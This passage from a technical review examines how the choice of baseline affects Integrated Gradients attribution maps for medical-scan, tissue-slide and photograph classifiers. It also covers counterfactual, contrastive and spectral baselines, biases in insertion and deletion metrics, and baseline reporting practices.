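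Choosing random baselines from the healthy class helped very little. With 50 such images, the shares outside the outline were 0.82, 0.92 and 0.74, almost the same as with 50 images from the whole training set. This comparison is weaker because the training set also contains healthy images, but the large gains came only when the healthy image was a version of the patient's own scan.

Like the pointing game, these measures score maps by their agreement with people, in this case medical experts. Geiger and colleagues also ran pixel-removal tests, but decided not to rely on them. They had taken the map from the black baseline and erased everything outside the outline, which should have made it do well, but it didn't consistently beat the others. They couldn't tell whether the classifier was using information outside the outline or the altered images were misleading it. If the classifier does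 use that information, the measures based on expert agreement overrate maps confined to the outline.

### How the generator's errors enter the map

A generated scan usually differs from the original in many places unrelated to the disease. Geiger and colleagues measured this indirectly by using the difference between the input and the counterfactual as an attribution map. On the X-rays, 97% of this map lay outside the outline with either generator. The average change per pixel was about twice as large inside the outline, but the area outside is much bigger.

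IG reduces the damage because it multiplies each difference by a gradient, so a change that the classifier ignores scores close to zero. With the same X-ray baselines, the share outside fell from 97% to between 85% and 88%, and on the brain scans it fell from about 90% to 60%. The map still contains any errors that the classifier responds to.

The X-ray counterfactuals were also the least convincing as healthy images. Geiger and colleagues compared groups of images by their distance in the classifier's internal features. Two groups of real healthy X-rays were 21 apart, and the diseased X-rays were 414 from the healthy ones. The diffusion model's counterfactuals were still 348 from the healthy X-rays, and the autoencoder's were 388 away. For brain scans, the autoencoder reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291. The small reduction for X-rays probably explains much of why the X-ray maps improved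 so little. Adding noise to the counterfactuals made the maps worse on all three datasets.

### Tissue slides

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) samples real tissue from the opposite class instead of generating images. The method explains classifiers for microscope slides, which are so large that a program first cuts them into patches. A pretrained network turns each patch into a list of features, and the classifier combines these to label the slide, so attribution goes to patches rather than pixels. For a slide with a tumour, the baseline consists of patch features sampled from 30 tumour-free slides.

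Vu and colleagues reject an all-zero baseline because zero may have an unintended meaning among learned features. They also reject the dataset's average, which leans towards the most common class, and random patches, which may come from the same class as the input. Each patch in their baseline is realistic, but the baseline isn't close to the input because a patch from one slide has no natural counterpart on another.

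Their method also changes the output that IG explains. If zₖ is the logit of class k, they replace F with the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of the baseline:

D(x) = Σₖ (zₖ(x) − zₖ(x'))²

The scores sum to D(x), because D is zero at the baseline. If the logits were linear, each feature's score would be a weighted sum of its ordinary IG scores for all the classes, with each class weighted by the total change in its logit. A feature can therefore score highly by raising the target's logit or by lowering a rival's.

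Vu and colleagues test the maps by starting with patches from the opposite class, replacing them with the slide's own patches in order of attribution, and recording how soon the classifier gives the right label. The table shows some of the scores; higher is better. CLAM is a widely used slide classifier, and the simple network is a smaller alternative.

| Method | Breast cancer spread, CLAM | Breast cancer spread, simple network | Squamous lung cancer, CLAM | Lung adenocarcinoma, simple network |
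|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.893 | 0.961 | 0.396 | 0.140 |
| IG | 0.891 | 0.962 | 0.396 | 0.139 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.737 | 0.850 | 0.424 | 0.302 |
| Contrastive Integrated Gradients | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.603 | 0.281 |

Contrastive Integrated Gradients usually scores highest, although Integrated Decision Gradients scores higher on lung adenocarcinoma with the simple network. The pattern is similar for the three kidney cancers. With CLAM, Contrastive Integrated Gradients scored 0.776 on clear cell carcinoma, against 0.729 for IG. On the papillary and chromophobe types it scored about 0.2, while IG scored about 0.09, no better than a random ranking.

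These results are weak evidence about the opposite-class baseline, because all the IG-based methods used it and no other baseline was tested. The plain gradient, which needs no baseline, did as well as IG on most slides. The test also fills the missing patches with tissue from the opposite class, which may favour maps made with that baseline.

### Moving a photograph towards another class

Ordinary photographs have no healthy version to use as a baseline, but a program can change a photograph until the classifier predicts a different class. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, start from the fact that class probabilities sum to 1. The gradients of these probabilities therefore sum to zero, so any change that raises the target class's probability lowers the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount. In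 this sense, recognising a koala is the same as distinguishing it from every other class.

Pan and colleagues' method picks a false class, such as "polecat", and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises its probability. At each step it multiplies the target class's gradient by the change in each pixel and adds the result to the attribution map, with the sign reversed because the path runs away from the input. It stops when the false class ranks first or the steps run out. The last image is the baseline, although they describe the method as not needing a reference.

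That image is an adversarial example. It meets the class condition but still looks like a koala. The path ends as soon as the polecat ranks first, so the koala's probability may still be substantial, as with a boundary baseline.

Zhuo and Ge seek a baseline further inside the other class. Their method, IG2, takes a real photograph from that class as a reference and changes the input step by step so that its representation in the network's second-to-last layer approaches the reference's. The sequence of images is the path, and the last image is the baseline. A pixel's score is the sum, over the steps, of the gradient of the target class's output times the gradient of the distance to the reference. A pixel therefore scores highly only if it affects both the output and the distance.

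A test on images of faulty semiconductor wafers separates the effect of the baseline from the effect of the path. Its location score is the chance that a pixel inside the marked fault ranks above one outside it.

| Path | Baseline | Location | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight | Fault-free wafers | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight | IG2's baseline | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
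| IG2's path | IG2's baseline | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Nearly all of the gain in location score comes from the baseline, while most of the gain in insertion score comes from the path. On ImageNet, the full method had a location score of 0.805, compared with 0.536 for integrated gradients with a black baseline.

Zhuo and Ge say that their baseline stays close to realistic images of the other class, but nothing in the search enforces this. Jacobsen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that very different pictures can have the same logits, and they may also have the same activations in the layer just before the logits. When Geiger and colleagues tried IG2 on their scans, it did worse than a black baseline on all three datasets. On the brain scans, 91% of its attribution fell outside the outline. Unrealistic baselines may be the reason, though IG2 is also sensitive to its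 step size and may have needed different settings.

### Which other class to use

In medicine, the natural choice of opposite class is usually "healthy", although a doctor deciding between two disorders would learn more from a baseline that shows the other disorder. An ImageNet image has 999 other classes to choose from, and the choice changes the attribution map. When Pan and colleagues compared a koala with toilet tissue, the map highlighted only the koala. When they compared it with a polecat, the map also highlighted the tree trunk, perhaps because polecats don't live in trees.

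Pan and colleagues deal with this by adding the maps for 20 randomly chosen classes. On Inception-v3, the insertion score rose from 0.408 with one class to 0.561 with 20, and most of the gain came from the first ten. IG with a black baseline scored 0.294, and the plain gradient scored 0.537. The deletion score got slightly worse as they added classes, from 0.043 to 0.048, and IG's was better, at 0.032. They give the deletion results less weight because scores that low are unreliable.

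Adding the maps also means that the scores no longer sum to the change in probability along a single path. If the koala's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40 on each of 20 paths, the scores sum to 11 instead of 0.55. Dividing by 20 brings the sum back to 0.55, but the resulting map is an average over 20 comparisons and may not match any one of them.

Zhuo and Ge tested whether the other class should resemble the target. For photographs with a distracting object, such as a saxophone with its player, references from the classifier's top few predictions raised the location score from 0.864 to 0.905. For objects on a plain background, these references lowered the score from 0.781 to 0.755, because the maps covered less of the object. Random classes are therefore a reasonable default, and a similar class is better when the user wants to know why the classifier didn't choose that class. IG2 typically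 averages over about ten references, which makes it take 10 to 20 times as long as IG.

### Circularity and unchanged pixels

The autoencoder's search uses the classifier's prediction of whether an image is healthy, and the result is then used to explain the same classifier. He and Gori (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* that counterfactuals made this way inherit the classifier's biases, including its reliance on shortcuts. Their alternative learns, without using the classifier, which features healthy and diseased images share and which belong to only one group, then swaps only the group-specific features.

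Inheriting the classifier's shortcut can be an advantage for attribution. Suppose a classifier recognises a collapsed lung partly by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A search guided by the classifier would tend to remove the tube, which would then appear in the map and reveal the shortcut. If a generator repaired the lung but left the tube in place, the tube would score zero, and the map would look medically correct while hiding the classifier's reliance on the tube.

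The greater danger of a guided search is that it can produce an image that the classifier labels healthy but that still shows the disease. The decoder makes this less likely because it tends to produce images like those it was trained on. Still, a confidence of 0.99 from the classifier being explained is not independent evidence that the image is healthy. A doctor or a second classifier could check the image.

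Even a perfect counterfactual gives zero to every pixel it leaves unchanged, including those the classifier depends on. In the earlier model F = x₁x₂, the first pixel scored zero with the baseline (1, 0), although the output would be zero without it. Similarly, a dark patch may indicate a collapsed lung only because of the ribs around it, but the ribs would score zero. Akhtar and Jalwana's minimum pixel difference δ avoids such zeros but also changes healthy tissue. To find out whether the classifier relies on the ribs, a user has to alter them and rerun the classifier.

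## Black, average and blurred baselines compared on the same network

Many of the comparisons so far changed something else along with the baseline, such as the path. Kim and colleagues changed only the baseline. They used 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 classifier, and computed maps from three baselines: an image of zeros (which they call black), a single-colour image with the average value of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the input. They did this for IG and two methods that follow other paths, Guided IG and their own Spectral IG.

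They scored the maps with DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. Higher is better, and an uninformative ranking scores about zero.

| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.032 |

IG's score nearly doubles when a blurred copy of the input replaces the black baseline, a gain as large as those usually reported for new attribution methods. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison on the same network, Blur IG scored 0.312 and IG, starting from black, scored 0.159. With a blurred baseline, IG would have come close to Blur IG. So when a new method beats IG with a black baseline, part of its lead may come from the choice of baseline.

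The best baseline depends on the method. IG does best with the blurred copy, Guided IG with the average colour and Spectral IG with black. Changing the baseline also changes how the methods rank. Guided IG comes first with the average colour and last with the blurred copy.

Some of these gaps are small, and Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The three black-baseline scores also appear in their main results, with values that differ from these by about 0.003. Guided IG's lead of 0.007 over Spectral IG with the average colour could therefore be due to chance, but IG's improvement of 0.147 almost certainly isn't.

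### How a path can make the baseline matter less

Guided IG starts and ends at the same images as IG, but instead of changing every pixel at once, it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients towards the input at each step (a tenth of the pixels in this test). This is meant to avoid images where the output changes erratically. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* objects that avoiding large gradients also discards useful information.

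Spectral IG treats each colour channel of x − x' as a matrix and splits it into simple patterns with a singular value decomposition:

x − x' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and here σᵢ is its strength, not a blur width. In photographs, the strongest patterns usually hold the broad structure and the weakest hold fine detail and noise. IG's cross-fade adds them all at the same rate. Spectral IG adds pattern i steadily between α = sᵢ and α = sᵢ + ω, where

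sᵢ = (1 − ω) × (1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

Kim and colleagues set ω to 0.4. The strongest pattern then enters between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. Setting ω to 1 gives IG.

A four-pixel image shows how this can reduce colour blindness. Suppose three pixels are white (1) and the bottom right one, d, is black (0). The output is (1 − d) × b, where b is the pixel above d, so it equals 1 for this image. With a black baseline, IG gives d a score of zero because d never changes.

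If the patterns enter one after the other, the first raises d to 0.45 and b to 0.72, and the second returns d to 0 and raises b to 1. Brightening d lowers the output only a little because b is still dim, but darkening d again raises it more because b is now bright. As a result, d gets a score of 0.22 and b gets 0.78. With a white baseline, only d changes, and both methods give it the full score of 1. The gap between d's scores under the two baselines is therefore 1 with IG and 0.78 with the spectral path.

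Choosing a different path can make the baseline matter less only because the classifier's output is not linear in the pixels. For a linear classifier, every path between two images gives the same attribution map.

Another reason is that a single-colour image is just one of these patterns in each channel, so switching the baseline from black to the average colour changes only that pattern in x − x'. The pattern is often strong and enters early, so the later part of the path probably changes little.

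A blurred baseline already contains the image's broad structure, so a path that adds broad structure first has less to add. The scores fit this explanation. Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with the black baseline, 0.053 with the average colour and only 0.010 with the blurred copy.

Spectral IG's stability also depends on ω. Kim and colleagues compared values of ω using the black baseline, which may have helped that baseline's score. On this network, raising ω from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered DiffID from 0.342 to 0.230.

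### Brightness and outlines

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, also found that the baseline had little influence when they used a different path. Their method, SAMP, changes a batch of pixels at each step, choosing the batch that gradients predict will change the output most. This concentrates the attribution on few pixels. The final map is the sum of the maps from two paths, one that adds the input's pixels to a baseline and one that replaces the input's pixels with a baseline.

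Zhang and colleagues tried black, white, uniform noise and Gaussian noise as baselines. The outlines in the maps hardly changed, but the overall brightness did. Completeness explains some of the change in brightness, since a baseline with a different output changes the total attribution divided among the pixels. The evidence is limited because they compared the maps by eye and did not include a blurred copy of the image as a baseline.

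DiffID uses only the pixels' ranking, so IG's large change in score means the baseline altered which pixels ranked highest, not just the brightness of the map.

SAMP's results also show how closely a method can fit a measure. The path that removes pixels gave a better deletion score by itself (0.108) than the path that adds them (0.199). The path that adds pixels gave a much better insertion score, 1.330 against 0.659. (Their scores can exceed 1.)

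### The replacement value is another baseline

DiffID can't decide which baseline is best, because the value that replaces each removed pixel is itself a baseline.

Suppose a classifier's output is F = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and the input is (0.8, 1), which gives 0.88. IG scores the two pixels 0.48 and 0.40 from a black baseline, but 0.18 and 0.20 from a mid-grey baseline (0.5), so the baseline changes which pixel ranks higher. The table shows tests of both maps with two replacement values. For example, when black replaces the removed pixels, the black-baseline map's deletion curve passes through 0.88, 0.40 and 0, and the area under it is 0.42.

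| Replacement value | Map | Insertion | Deletion | DiffID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | IG from black | 0.460 | 0.420 | 0.04 |
| Black | IG from grey | 0.420 | 0.460 | −0.04 |
| Grey | IG from black | 0.685 | 0.695 | −0.01 |
| Grey | IG from grey | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.01 |

Each attribution map outscores the others when the test replaces pixels with that map's own baseline. Taking the difference between the insertion and deletion scores doesn't remove this advantage, because both tests favour the same map.

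This holds for any linear classifier. If pixel i has weight wᵢ, replacing it with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which equals the pixel's IG score with baseline r. Removing pixels from the highest score to the lowest therefore produces the largest drops first, so no other map can get a better deletion score.

*Back to the Baseline* proves the case where the replacement is zero. It also states that if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the removed pixels, the plain gradient gives the best ranking. That ranking should be reversed, because such noise brightens pixels on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The proof still shows that the best ranking depends on the replacement.

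Real classifiers aren't linear, so a map doesn't always score best when the test uses its baseline as the replacement. Brunke and colleagues' flamingo was an exception. Still, when *Back to the Baseline* ranked more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 by deletion score, the ranking changed substantially with the replacement. It also varied for insertion minus deletion, the combination DiffID uses.

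Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 replacements, but this is only limited reassurance because the test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. The test may mostly give high scores to maps that quickly turn a strange image into a normal one.

DiffID builds on Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, which start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. Kim and colleagues don't state which replacement values they used. If they kept the blurred copy, that may have favored IG with the blurred baseline.

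The accuracy and softmax information curves, introduced with XRAI in 2019, have the same problem. Both start from a blurred copy and restore the highest-ranked pixels first. The accuracy curve plots the share of images classified correctly, and the softmax curve plots the probability of the target class, each against an estimate of how much information the image has regained. Restoring a pixel in a smooth region changes almost nothing, because the blurred copy already has nearly the original value there. A map made with a blurred baseline gives such pixels scores near zero, so few of the early restorations are wasted on them.

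One response is to fill in the missing pixels more carefully. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked eight attribution methods under two removal orders, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. With a fixed replacement value, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. In one comparison, IG averaged over noisy copies of the input was the best method in one order and the worst in the other. When the test instead estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added some noise, the rankings in that comparison agreed. This agreement makes the result less arbitrary, but both orders use the same replacement rule, which could bias them in the same way.

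A generative model could fill in the removed pixels more realistically, but it can restore the evidence they contained. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution map would rank the snow highest, so it would be removed first, but the generator would paint in more snow and the classifier's output would barely fall.

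### Tests on vision transformers

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tests its own method, ERIG, with twelve baselines on ResNet101 and on EVA-02, a vision transformer. The table shows four of these baselines. Overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches the object's outline. Higher scores are better except for deletion.

| Network and baseline | Insertion | Deletion | Accuracy information curve | Overlap |
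|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, black | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.891 | 0.132 |
| EVA-02, average colour | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.896 | 0.123 |
| EVA-02, blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.564 | 0.911 | 0.097 |
| EVA-02, Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.558 | 0.904 | 0.032 |
| ResNet101, black | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.661 | 0.162 |
| ResNet101, average colour | 0.490 | 0.328 | 0.682 | 0.156 |
| ResNet101, blurred copy | 0.478 | 0.337 | 0.672 | 0.154 |
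| ResNet101, Gaussian noise | 0.457 | 0.330 | 0.655 | 0.158 |

On both networks, the blurred copy scores better than black on the accuracy information curve but worse on insertion and deletion. We would expect this if the curve favours blurred baselines because it starts from a blurred image. The support is weak, however, because on ResNet101 the average colour and white (0.688) both scored better than the blurred copy on the curve.

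Gaussian noise has the best insertion score of the four baselines on EVA-02, but its maps overlap the object only about a quarter as much as those from the black baseline, so relying on one measure can be misleading. On ResNet101, switching from black to Gaussian noise hardly changes the overlap, so a baseline that works on one network may do badly on another.

Black and the average colour give similar results here, unlike in Kim and colleagues' test of IG. This is probably because ERIG doesn't multiply gradients by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. At each step it divides the change in output among the pixels according to their squared gradients, so a pixel that matches the baseline can still receive a nonzero score. These results are therefore weak evidence about how IG would behave on a transformer.

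The replacement value also matters for transformers. *Back to the Baseline* repeated its tests on a transformer, using nine replacement values and 6,000 maps. Deletion rankings were as unstable as on ResNet50, and insertion rankings were slightly unstable.

### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of choosing one baseline, a user can average over many. Expected Gradients does this by drawing baselines from a distribution D, usually the training images:

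EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ]

Here E is the average over baselines x' drawn from D and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scores sum to F(x) minus the average of F over the baselines.

In the earlier model F = (1 − x₁)x₂ with input (0, 1), a black baseline gave the pixels scores of 0 and 1, and a white one gave 1 and 0. Averaging the scores with each baseline drawn half the time gives ½ and ½, so both pixels get a nonzero score. But drawing black three quarters of the time gives ¼ and ¾, so the user still has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single image.

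Drawing baselines from the training set can also violate the class condition. With 1,000 equally common classes, only about one baseline in 1,000 belongs to the target class, but in a medical dataset where half the patients have the disease, half of the baselines show it too. If the classifier is confident and correct, its average output on the baselines is about 0.5, so the scores for a diseased scan sum to only about 0.5. Drawing only from healthy patients would avoid this.

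*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes Expected Gradients for treating all baselines as equally informative, and instead gives better baselines more weight. The user then has to decide what makes a baseline better.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw the baselines from the straight line between a starting image x' and the input. A gradient at position α counts only for baselines that lie before α, so the average reduces to a single weighted integral:

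(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

G(α) is the share of baselines that lie before α. If the baselines are spread evenly along the line, G(α) = α. This takes no more computation than Integrated Gradients, whereas Expected Gradients needs many samples.

The method still depends heavily on x'. If x' is black, every black pixel in the input scores zero, because all the sampled baselines are black there too.

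Kamalov and colleagues also prove that, under a simple model of random gradient noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third of IG's. But the weights average ½, so the scores shrink too. If a pixel's true gradient is constant along the path, its score halves, and the noise relative to the score rises by about 15%. The method also gives less weight to the start of the path, where the output often rises most.

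### Reporting the baseline with the map

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so a map means little unless the reader knows those assumptions. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution. It builds on five choices behind attribution methods, including the reference (their word for the baseline) and the path.

A baseline's name doesn't fully specify the image used. Kim and colleagues describe one of their baselines as a Gaussian-blurred copy but don't give the blur width in their account of the comparison, so a reader can't tell whether ResNet18 still recognised the objects. "Mean" could refer to either the average of each photograph or the average of the whole dataset.

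The "black" baseline may not have been black. Kim and colleagues' published code fills the default baseline with zeros in whatever units the network receives. ImageNet networks usually receive standardised values, in which zero is the dataset's average colour. If Kim and colleagues standardised the photographs before creating the baseline, their "black" image was a brownish grey, and their "mean" image must have been some other average.

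Researchers can prevent this confusion by publishing the baseline image, or the code that makes it, and stating whether its pixel values are from before or after standardisation. They should also report the classifier's top class for the baseline and the probability of the target class, so that readers can check the class condition. If they score attribution maps by removing pixels, they should report the values that replace those pixels.
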